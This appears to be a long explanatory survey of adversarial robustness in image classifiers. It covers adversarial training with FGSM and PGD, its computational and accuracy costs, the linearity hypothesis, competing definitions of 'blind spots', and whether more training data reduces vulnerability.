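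Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. This min-max objective makes the attack part of the training problem. If training could bring its value close to zero, very few images would have a perturbation within the budget that fools the model, regardless of the attack used to search for one.

Mądry and colleagues solved the inner problem approximately with PGD. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current parameters, then makes an ordinary training update on the perturbed images with their original labels. It has to make new perturbations each time because the old ones become less effective as the parameters change.

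Changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, so this procedure might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem implies that this shift can be ignored for smooth functions. At the worst perturbation, no small allowed move raises the loss to first order, so the slope of the maximum equals the slope with that perturbation held fixed. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in the experiments.

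Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a less computationally intensive version, with FGSM in the inner step. It cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with $\varepsilon$ randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and the error was still 86.2%. Both kinds of training used images at the same distance from the originals, so covering the neighbourhood of each image with random samples barely reduced the error. Random changes nearly cancel in the linear sum, so they rarely produce an image that is difficult for the network.

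The results with PGD were much stronger, and in 2017 they were a landmark. The table gives the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks.

| Test images | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

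Within that budget, the problem looked nearly solved on MNIST, but the CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the images under attack, and Mądry and colleagues called its robustness "still far from satisfactory". The MNIST accuracy also depended on the strength of the attack. It was 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. Robust accuracy measured by running an attack is therefore only an upper limit, which a better attack may lower. The best CIFAR-10 models have since passed 75% robust accuracy.

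The networks also had to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small ones against PGD, the networks learned to give every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. Their explanation is that a simple boundary may separate a set of points, but separating boxes drawn around those points can require a much more complicated one.

### What robustness costs

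Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, roughly as much work as one ordinary training update. Training with the 7 steps used for CIFAR-10 therefore takes about 8 times as much computation as usual, and training with the 40 steps used for MNIST takes about 41 times as much.

Returning to a single step reduces computation but can cause "catastrophic overfitting". *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a sudden drop in accuracy against PGD to nearly zero, often within one pass through the training data, while accuracy against FGSM rises and may even exceed accuracy on unaltered images. After such a collapse, a network trained with single steps of a fixed size handled FGSM perturbations of 6/255 well but failed at 2/255. It had learned the right answer near the points visited in training, but its decision boundary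 had bent so that it misclassified points between them. In this case, thin coverage during training does cause the errors. Varying the step size during training prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments. The method adjusts the size using gradients that training already computes, so it adds almost no computation.

Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in the table had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard, mostly by comparing each with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar design.

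| Dataset and budget | Models on the leaderboard | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 points |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related design as the reference. Excluding these models changes the CIFAR-100 figure to −14.0 and hardly affects the others. Only two models beat their references, each by about 0.4 points. These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, so the loss in accuracy has shrunk.

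The linear classifier suggests where the loss of accuracy comes from. Suppose a pixel favours the correct label by a small amount $\mu$ on average. Giving it a weight $w$ adds $w\mu$ to the average margin on unaltered images, but an attacker can subtract $\varepsilon |w|$. If $\mu$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, the pixel raises the average margin on unaltered images but lowers it under attack. A robust classifier will tend to ignore this pixel and the thousands like it, and so lose whatever accuracy they supplied. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the general form of this argument to Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that accuracy and robustness must conflict for certain distributions of data, and to Ilyas and colleagues, who traced the conflict to features that predict the label but are sensitive to small changes.

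It is less clear whether real photographs are distributed in that way. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off inherent to adversarial training, but it also cites theoretical doubts that robustness must reduce accuracy, and it aims to improve both. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with FGSM slightly improved clean accuracy on MNIST, whose digits have few faint cues to lose. The error fell from 0.94% to 0.84% with the same network and to about 0.78% with a larger one.

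*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports results from training on a mix of unaltered images and images perturbed at several budgets. In one setting, a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, correctly classified 92.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 80.4% at a budget of 2/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. Doubling the relative weight on unaltered images had the expected effect on a larger network, which gained 0.4 points on unaltered images and lost 1.6 at 8/255, but the ResNet-18 improved on both. These differences are small, but they suggest that current methods don't always reach the limit of what is possible, even if a limit exists.

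### How far linearity explains the weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. This contradicted Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, which a highly nonlinear function might create. If the linear account is right, the direction of a change should matter more than the exact point it reaches. Consistent with this, when Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a digit by larger and larger steps in the FGSM direction, the label scores changed almost linearly, and the network kept giving the wrong answer over a wide range of step sizes.

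The account also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained for the same task may learn roughly the same weights, so a change that exploits one network's weights would also work against another's. Goodfellow and colleagues made examples against a maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Averaging out the quirks of individual networks helped little, since an ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against it. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes.

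A recent proof supports the role of dimension. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) considered convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random parameters and two possible labels. They proved that a single gradient step changes the network's answer with probability of at least 95%. For typical inputs, the step has a length of about $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this is about 1/388 of the image's length, up to a constant factor. The proof shows that the output is usually close to zero while the gradient is not. It also shows that the gradient barely changes over the short distance of the step, so the network is nearly linear there.

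The proof covers untrained networks of fixed depth whose layers do not widen much and whose units respond smoothly. An untrained network has not learned any correct answers that a small change could turn into wrong ones, but its sensitivity to such changes cannot be caused by gaps in a training set.

Evidence from trained networks is less favourable to the linear account. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, took networks made of many exactly linear pieces and counted the pieces on the straight line from an image to its FGSM example. The simplest reading of the hypothesis requires both images to lie on one piece, but the line crossed many borders between pieces. On MNIST, the median line in the FGSM direction crossed 1.36 times as many borders as a line in a random direction. These crossings would not matter if the slopes on either side were similar,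 but the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Carlini and Wagner, who found that the target label's logit rose almost in proportion to the distance along the line from an image to their adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold because a gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and most of them can change greatly while the slope along one particular line stays about the same. The correlation can also be high even if the logit's path curves somewhat. Neither result shows that the gradient at the original image predicts how far the scores will move.

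Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, directly measured how far the linear prediction holds for seven modern image encoders. They moved away from each image in random directions and recorded the distance at which the encoder's response first differed from the prediction by more than 10%. The median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder, where one grey level is an average (root-mean-square) change of one step out of 255. A full budget of 8/255 is therefore at least 25 times the median distance. In the direction where an encoder is most sensitive, the prediction failed at even smaller distances. At about one grey level, the typical response was less than a fifth as large as predicted. The shift of 47 in the worked example would therefore greatly overestimate the shift in a real network.

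They also tested DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear, steps to the nearest predicted boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The first step would always succeed on a truly linear classifier, but across four classifiers it succeeded for between 8.5% and 39.4% of images. Still, it typically closed the gap between the two labels' scores by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, and a few more steps usually changed the label. These first steps were around a tenth of a grey level, so the linear approximation is roughly right for the closest adversarial examples. For changes near the usual size limits, it gives a useful direction but a poor estimate of the effect, which is consistent with PGD succeeding where FGSM fails.

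The linearity hypothesis has most trouble explaining adversarially trained networks. If excessive linearity caused adversarial examples, training that makes networks more robust should also make them less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces around images in robust networks, which makes those networks more linear. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that adversarial training left the range of the linear prediction almost unchanged, at 0.20 to 0.23 grey levels, but shrank the predicted response about fortyfold at the largest training budget. Robust networks differ mainly in having gentler slopes. Linearity explains how a steep slope spread over many pixels produces an error, but not why ordinary training leaves slopes so steep when a network of the same design, trained on perturbed copies of the same images, can have much gentler ones.

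## What a training blind spot is

Researchers have used "blind spot" for at least four different things. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) use it for unexplained weaknesses close to almost every input. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses it for valid inputs in regions that the training data barely cover. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses it for large, visible changes to which a model does not respond. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a recognisable group of images on which a model does badly even when there is no attacker.

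Only Zhang and colleagues' definition attributes the weakness to thin training coverage. A training blind spot is therefore a kind or region of valid input that training covered too thinly to determine the model's behaviour there. Examples could include foggy photographs for a classifier trained on sunny ones, or rare character codes for a language model. It remains to be shown that such gaps make a model easier to attack, and that they can be recognised without attacking the model and watching it fail.

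### Weaknesses near every input

Szegedy and colleagues reported "intrinsic blind spots" but did not explain them. In this sense, "blind spot" is just another name for an adversarial example.

Goodfellow and colleagues placed the fault in "our training algorithms" because different networks often misclassify the same altered images. This doesn't identify what the algorithms miss. Their own explanation was that the networks are too linear, not that the training data lacks some kind of image.

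### Valid inputs that training barely covered

Adversarial training uses perturbed copies of the training images. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that even perfect adversarial training would protect only the neighbourhoods of the originals. A new image might lie outside all of these neighbourhoods. The model could still classify it correctly, because accuracy may extend further from the training data than robustness does, but a small perturbation might fool it.

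Zhang and colleagues call an image a blind-spot image if people recognise it easily and the model labels it correctly, but an attacker can still find an adversarial example close to it. The blind-spot image is not an adversarial example. An attacker first makes a harmless change to an image to produce a blind-spot image, then perturbs that image within the usual budget. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training never guaranteed protection against this attack, because the harmless change can exceed the budget.

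To find out whether distance from the training data matters, they needed a way to measure it. They rejected pixel distances, which match the likeness between images poorly, and used a neural network's activations instead. Let $h(x)$ be the list of activations that one late layer computes for image $x$, called its embedding. Let $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(k)}$ be the $k$ training images whose embeddings lie nearest to it. The distance from $x$ to the training set is

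$$D(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h(x) - h(x^{(i)}) \rVert_2.$$

With $k = 5$, the value they mostly used, this is the average distance from a test image to its five nearest training images. The distance is low when the test image closely resembles several training images.

Zhang and colleagues sorted test images into bins by this distance and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the images that an adversarially trained model classified correctly. The attack success rate tended to rise with distance on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, the trend also held when they raised $k$ to 10, 100 and 1,000. It did not depend on whether the embedding came from an adversarially trained network or an ordinary one.

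The trend is a correlation and could have another explanation. An image far from all the training images is often odd, such as a badly written 4, and an odd image may lie close to the boundary between two labels regardless of what the training set contained. Attacking only correctly classified images doesn't rule this out, because it excludes images already over the boundary but keeps those right beside it.

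### Grey backgrounds and white digits

A better test changes the images and leaves everything else alone. Zhang and colleagues did this with an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at a budget of 0.3 and released for others to attack. They changed the contrast and brightness of the test digits by applying

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

to every pixel, with pixel values running from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white. Scaling by $\alpha = 0.7$ pulls both extremes towards mid-grey, and adding $\beta = 0.15$ brightens the whole picture. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 1, the background rises from 0 to 0.3 while the strokes stay at 1. The result is a white digit on dark grey, which anyone can read.

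The model could also recognize the altered digits, with 98.1% accuracy compared with 98.2% on the originals, but the attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 99.95%.

Scaling by 0.9 reduces the contrast between stroke and background, so a perturbation of 0.3 becomes larger relative to the digit. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a budget reduced in proportion, to 0.27. The choice of budget matters a great deal for the mildest change, scaling by 0.9 with no shift, where the attack succeeds on 75.2% of images at a budget of 0.3 but only 15.2% at 0.27. The smaller budget seems the fairer comparison, because shrinking an image's contrast and its perturbation together should leave the problem equally hard.

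| Scale and shift | Background | Strokes | Accuracy | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, reduced budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9, no shift | 0.05 | 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.9, shift 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.5% |
| 0.8, no shift | 0.10 | 0.90 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.3% |
| 0.8, shift 0.1 | 0.20 | 1 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
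| 0.7, no shift | 0.15 | 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.45% |
| 0.7, shift 0.15 | 0.30 | 1 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The stricter count lowers the success rate most for images that were scaled but not shifted. With scaling by 0.8, for example, the rate falls from 94.85% to 52.3%. The rate falls less for shifted images, and in the bottom row the attack succeeds almost every time even with a budget of 0.21.

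Certified models were also vulnerable. Wong and Kolter had trained a digit model using a method that yields certificates, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Scaling the images' pixel values by 0.9 and shifting them by 0.05 left the model's accuracy at about 97.5%, but raised the attack success rate from 2.15% to 86.35%, or to 80.7% with the reduced budget. The certificates were still correct, because each one covers only a particular image and its neighbourhood, and the greyer copy is a different image.

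### Whether distance is the cause

Zhang and colleagues took these results as support for their account, in which the transformation moves a digit away from the training data and so into a blind spot. Their own measurements make this hard to accept, at least for distance as they defined it. They compared the distances of the original digits with those of digits scaled by 0.7 without a shift. The two distributions were so alike that they could not reliably tell the altered images from the originals. Yet attack success on the altered images was 98.6%, or 82.45% on the stricter count. If distance caused vulnerability, images at nearly the same distance should be about equally vulnerable. (They did not plot the distances for the more extreme images with the added shift.)

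The embedding may be a poor measure of distance, and a better one might show that the grey digits are far from the training data. But the claim that vulnerability follows distance would then depend on a measure that nobody has supplied. Without one, it is easy to argue in a circle. For example, Zhang and colleagues write that about half of CIFAR-10's test images already lie in blind spots, and their evidence is that attacks on those images succeed.

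They also compared whole datasets by reducing the embeddings to a few dimensions and then estimating the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between training and test images. They call the result a rough characterisation.

| Dataset | Attack budget | Divergence | Average distance to training set | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.423 | 6.4% |
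| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.399 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.571 | 0.672 | 37.9% |

The divergence and the success rate rank the three datasets in the same order, but this adds very little evidence because the rankings would match by chance one time in six. Each dataset also has its own budget, so the success rates do not measure the same thing, and the average distance ranks MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in the wrong order.

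Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give another reason to doubt the blind-spot explanation. They altered the training and test images in the same way, so that the two sets still matched, and trained a new model on each version. Robustness still changed a great deal. When they pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards black or white, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, although accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Robust accuracy was 65.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 86.6% on a version reduced to outlines. MNIST digits, unlike CIFAR-10 photographs, are almost pure black and white, and that difference alone could produce much of the contrast between datasets that Zhang and colleagues attributed to blind spots.

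### What the digit model had learned

The digit model's first layer offers a more specific explanation. Mądry and colleagues had found that only 3 of its 32 filters did anything, and that each of the three processed a single pixel at a time. Such a filter's output is zero until the pixel's value passes a threshold, then rises in proportion. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) puts the thresholds in the model that Zhang and colleagues attacked at about 0.3 for two of the filters and about 0.7 for the third.

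These values fit the training exactly. The background of an MNIST digit is 0, and an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it only to 0.3. A network that discards everything below 0.3 therefore discards nearly every change the attacker can make to the background. Strokes start at 1 and cannot fall below 0.7, so the filter with the higher threshold gives similar protection there. The network learned these filters through adversarial training, but the filters alone are not enough for robustness. When Mądry and colleagues built similar ones by hand into ordinary models, a simple attack fooled those models on every test image.

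Placing the digit on a grey background of 0.3 puts every background pixel exactly at the threshold, so any brightening passes through the filter. The strokes are still at 1 and still protected, but the background alone can account for the collapse.

Unlike the distance account, this explanation predicts that the attack's success should depend on how far an attacker can lift the background above 0.3, which is the background level plus the budget minus 0.3. Ranking by this quantity puts all 13 of Zhang and colleagues' success rates for the model in the right order. The attack succeeds on 9.7% of images at 0, 15.2% at 0.02, 52.3% at 0.04, 75.2% at 0.05, about 94% at 0.10, and 99.95% from 0.21 upwards. The quantity also explains the puzzling gap between the two counts for scaling by 0.9, because reducing the budget from 0.3 to 0.27 cuts it from 0.05 to 0.02. Any account in which greyer backgrounds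 and larger budgets both help the attacker would predict roughly this order, but it would not explain why the two should have equal weight. Two of the transformations give the same background of 0.10 with different strokes, and their success rates at a budget of 0.3 differ by little more than a percentage point.

The same sum, with 0.1 in place of 0.3, predicts the order of the nine success rates for Wong and Kolter's model. That model may therefore use a similar rule, though the order of nine numbers is weaker evidence than inspecting the filters.

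The thresholds may also explain why the distance measure did not detect the change. The adversarially trained network's embedding is computed after the filters have discarded most of the difference between a background of 0 and one of 0.15.

These results support a version of the coverage claim, but they do not show that distance is the cause. The network was trained on one background level and learned a rule that is safe at that level and useless at another. Models trained on reduced contrast do not have this problem. Ding and colleagues scaled training and test digits by the same factor, without a shift. When MNIST digits were rounded to pure black and white and then scaled by about 0.8, the trained models were 98.5% to 98.6% resilient to attack. With ordinary digits scaled by 0.93 to 0.97, the figure was around 95%. Their attack was weaker than Zhang and colleagues' and their network was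 different, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, grey backgrounds do not seem to be hard in themselves. The gap that mattered was in one property of the image, and a distance averaged over hundreds of activations can easily fail to reflect such a gap.

It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. Zhang and colleagues argue that no practical training set could cover every blind spot in high-dimensional data, though they note that adding variants of the training images might close some. The digit model's failure doesn't require high dimension, however, since one brightness setting was enough to produce it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds that adversarial vulnerability grows with image resolution, but does not establish whether the cause is geometry, the structure of real data or the classifiers.

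### Large changes that leave the answer alone

Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for changes that are obvious to people but leave the model's answer the same, which is the opposite of what an ordinary adversarial example does. Their method relies on directions that an ordinary attack does not use.

A linear classifier for two-pixel images might have the score $2x_1 + x_2$. Its gradient is the pair of weights, (2, 1), and moving along the gradient changes the score fastest. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.2 changes the score by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. This movement is at right angles to the gradient, and continuing it for any distance leaves the score unchanged. With two pixels there is only one such direction, but a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so there are 150,527 independent directions in which a linear classifier's score does not change.

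For a deep network, the gradient varies from place to place, but the argument holds at each point. Suppose that a path $\gamma(t)$ runs through images to which the model $f$ gives the same confidence $c$ for some label. Then $f(\gamma(t)) = c$ all along the path, so the rate of change is zero:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t)) = \nabla f(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t) = 0.$$

The direction of travel, $\gamma'(t)$, is therefore always at right angles to the gradient. A level set is the set of all images with the same confidence, and Balasubramanian and colleagues named their method level set traversal.

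It starts from one photograph, say of a goose, and heads towards another, say of a Scottish terrier. At each step, the program takes the difference $\Delta$ between the target and the current image and removes the part that lies along the gradient $g$ of the loss for "goose":

$$\Delta_\perp = \Delta - \frac{\Delta \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g.$$

The program moves a fraction of the way along what remains. Because the level set curves, a straight step drifts off it slightly, so the program adds a small correction that restores confidence in "goose". It stops if the confidence falls too far. The final image looks like a terrier, but the network still labels it a goose with very high confidence.

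The method worked for almost any pair of images. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each paired with five targets from other classes. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, the root-mean-square difference between the final images and their targets was 0.008, or about 2 steps out of 255. The average confidence along the straight line from the original photograph to the final image was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the original.

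Compared with the terrier photograph, the final image is an ordinary adversarial example, a dog picture with a faint perturbation that the network classifies as a goose. But the traversal also connects this image to the genuine goose photograph by an unbroken line of images that the network confidently classifies as "goose". When Balasubramanian and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples by standard methods and drew a straight line from each to a genuine image of the target class, confidence dropped to almost zero in between. Lines of confident "goose" classifications run from a single goose photograph towards pictures of any other class, so the region they form is shaped like a star with an enormous number of arms.

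By one measure, adversarial training made this insensitivity worse in a ResNet-50 but not in DeiT-S, a network of a different design. The researchers drew triangles between a source image and two of the final images, and measured the average confidence in the source label over points inside. The average was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for the adversarially trained one, even though the adversarially trained network was less confident about the source images themselves. For DeiT-S, the average fell from 0.68 to 0.59. Tramèr and colleagues had found something similar to the ResNet-50 result with digits, where models made robust to small changes ignored changes that altered the digit. The traversal also ended further from the target in both adversarially trained networks, and traces of the source were sometimes visible.

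A shortage of training images does not explain these blind spots well. ImageNet contains plenty of terriers, and the final image is very close to an ordinary photograph of one. Adding examples along every arm of the star would also be impractical, because the arms run towards nearly every image of every other class.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use a related observation to explain the weaknesses that Szegedy and colleagues found. They consider all the images to which a network gives one label with more than 90% confidence, and ask in how many directions this set extends. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

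$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the images along the $j$th of the perpendicular directions that best describe their spread. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single line, and the full number of dimensions if the variation is equal in every direction. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the confident images of a class scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a class scored about 10, or 20 by another method. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, then no image is far from it, and a small step will turn a dog or an aeroplane into a "cat". Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

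The size of that gap may partly reflect how the researchers sampled the "cat" region. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, so modest adjustments would leave the participation ratio near its maximum. The comparison is also uneven, because one set contains anything the network accepts as a cat, while the other contains only photographs that somebody took, not everything that people would accept as a cat. It is still remarkable that confident "cats" turn up wherever one starts in the noise. No training set contains labelled noise of this kind, so one could call this a coverage gap, though it includes almost the whole space of possible images and very few valid ones.

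### Groups of images on which a model fails unprompted

Plumb and colleagues define a blind spot as a set of images that share some describable feature and on which a classifier performs much worse than on the rest. These are ordinary errors on unaltered images. For example, a model might usually recognise zebras but miss those with people beside them. Some skin-cancer classifiers rely on the ink marks that dermatologists draw around suspicious lesions, so they perform differently on images without the marks.

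People usually find such groups by checking categories they thought of in advance. Plumb and colleagues studied programs that search without predefined categories. Their program, PlaneSpot, compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image to a point on a plane, adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate, and looks for clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, and a person inspects the top ones to see what the images have in common.

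To score these programs, the researchers needed classifiers with known blind spots, so they ran an experiment on how blind spots arise. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to classify whether a picture contained a square. For each network, they chose combinations of features, such as striped blue squares with text on a speckled background, and tried to make the network fail on exactly those pictures.

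| Treatment of the chosen pictures in training | Networks that learned the intended failures |
|---|---|
| Left out entirely | 0 of 50 |
| Each label flipped with probability 30% | 5 of 50 |
| Each label flipped with probability 50% | 36 of 50 |
| All labels wrong | All |

Leaving a group out of the training data never produced the failure, because a network that had seen squares, stripes, text and speckled backgrounds in other combinations could handle the missing one. Wrong labels were far more effective, because they trained the network to give an incorrect answer instead of leaving it to generalise. They did not always work on real photographs, however. The researchers mislabelled groups such as zebras, or elephants with people, in COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and the networks learned all the intended failures in 65 of 90 cases.

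PlaneSpot found 88% of the known blind spots in the synthetic pictures but 48% in the photographs, even though the standard for finding one was looser there. The other three programs found 43% to 79% in the synthetic pictures and 9% to 38% in the photographs. A common error was merging several blind spots into one, which makes it harder for a person to see what the images share.

The result for omitted groups is evidence against the simplest view of coverage, that a model fails wherever it has no examples. But this evidence is limited because the networks were already pretrained and each missing group was only a new combination of familiar features. Plumb and colleagues also caution that blind spots made by mislabelling may differ from those that arise naturally.

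They measured errors on unaltered pictures and did not attack the networks. The adversarially trained digit model would have passed the same test, because it correctly classified 98.1% of digits on a grey background even though its training data had no grey backgrounds. Its weakness appeared only under attack. A model can therefore be accurate on a group of images missing from its training data and still be vulnerable to small perturbations of those images.

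## Whether more training data would remove the weakness

If thin coverage leaves models easy to fool, then more data should make them harder to fool. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. Training settles a model's behaviour only near its training examples.
2. Images have so many dimensions that many valid inputs lie far from every example.
3. Attackers look for those inputs.
4. Wider coverage would therefore remove the weakness.

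Zhang and colleagues' account of blind spots comes close to this, though they doubted that any practical dataset could be large enough.

### Fooling a model on its own training images

An ordinary classifier is easy to fool even with small changes to its own training images, which should be the safest inputs if the weakness came from distance to the training data. Adversarial training perturbs training images, and this would achieve little if ordinary training had already made the model's answers reliable around each one.

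Training settles a model's answers over a much shorter distance from each training image than one might expect. An ordinary dataset lacks perturbed copies of its own images, and collecting more natural images does little to add them. A perturbed copy lies within a few grey levels of the original, but a camera almost never produces one, so a dataset can grow a thousandfold and still contain hardly any. Adversarial training adds these copies to the training data.

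In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images. It classified about 87% of test images correctly without an attack, but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, a network trained the same way classified around 90% of attacked test digits correctly, not much lower than its score on attacked training digits. For photographs, robustness on the training images largely failed to carry over to new ones, and a shortage of natural images is a plausible reason.

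Only some attackers look for inputs far from the training data. Zhang and colleagues did so when they changed the contrast of digits to find images that the training data covered thinly, but a standard attack stays close to a natural image and is not guided by where the training data lie. Biggio and colleagues found that drifting into regions without training data can even make an attack fail.

### How many examples robustness needs

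Schmidt and colleagues also proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. Their proof concerns an artificial dataset with two equally likely classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z,$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed pattern that the learner does not know, $z$ is random noise drawn independently for every number from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The pattern has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise may be as strong as a constant times $d^{1/4}$, which for large $d$ is much stronger than the pattern in any single number. The attacker may move each number by up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is at most a quarter.

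Being far from the training data does not by itself make a model's answer unreliable. In this dataset, every example is far from every other. Even two examples of the same class typically lie about $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart, which for large $d$ is much more than the distance of $2\sqrt{d}$ between the centres of the two classes. Yet a linear classifier can label new examples with 99% accuracy using a single training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. These weights are mostly noise, but that noise is unrelated to the noise in a new example, so their products largely cancel when the classifier sums them. The faint pattern appears in both and adds up to a score of about $d$.

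An attacker prevents the cancellation. As with any linear classifier, the attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon$ times the total size of the weights, and the noise makes the weights large. If the learner averages $n$ examples, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker's shift is roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d/\sqrt{n}$. This falls below the score of $d$ once $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$. Since $\sigma^2$ can be as large as a constant times $\sqrt{d}$, the number of examples needed is on the order of

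$$n \approx \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

A more sophisticated learning method would not help much. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any learning method gets nearly half its answers wrong under attack, about as many as if it gave every input the same label. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of the pattern is smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the attacker can subtract the whole estimate and leave the learner no information about the class. The attacker needs only one fixed perturbation per class and doesn't need to know which classifier the learner chose.

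The square root of $d$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The theorem shows how the data requirement grows with dimension in one simple case. These numbers are not estimates of how much more data real classifiers need, because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified and photographs are not a pattern plus independent noise.

This case is also the most favourable one for the coverage argument. Enough extra ordinary, unperturbed examples do remove the weakness within the budget, because the learner averages them in a way that suits this dataset. A deep network with ordinary training may not make similar use of extra photographs.

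The number of examples needed for robustness can depend heavily on the classifier. In a second artificial dataset, every number is either +1 or −1, and each agrees with the pattern for its class slightly more often than not. As in the first dataset, one example is enough for ordinary learning, but a linear classifier needs many more to resist attack. A classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding erases any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a similar rounding step to an MNIST network gave it close to the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. They suggested that CIFAR-10, which has no such shortcut, may be too small to train a standard network robustly.

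More training data may not be enough. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, uses related theory to argue that robust models also need many parameters, because the less a network's output is allowed to change between nearby inputs, the more parameters it needs.

### More photographs with ordinary training

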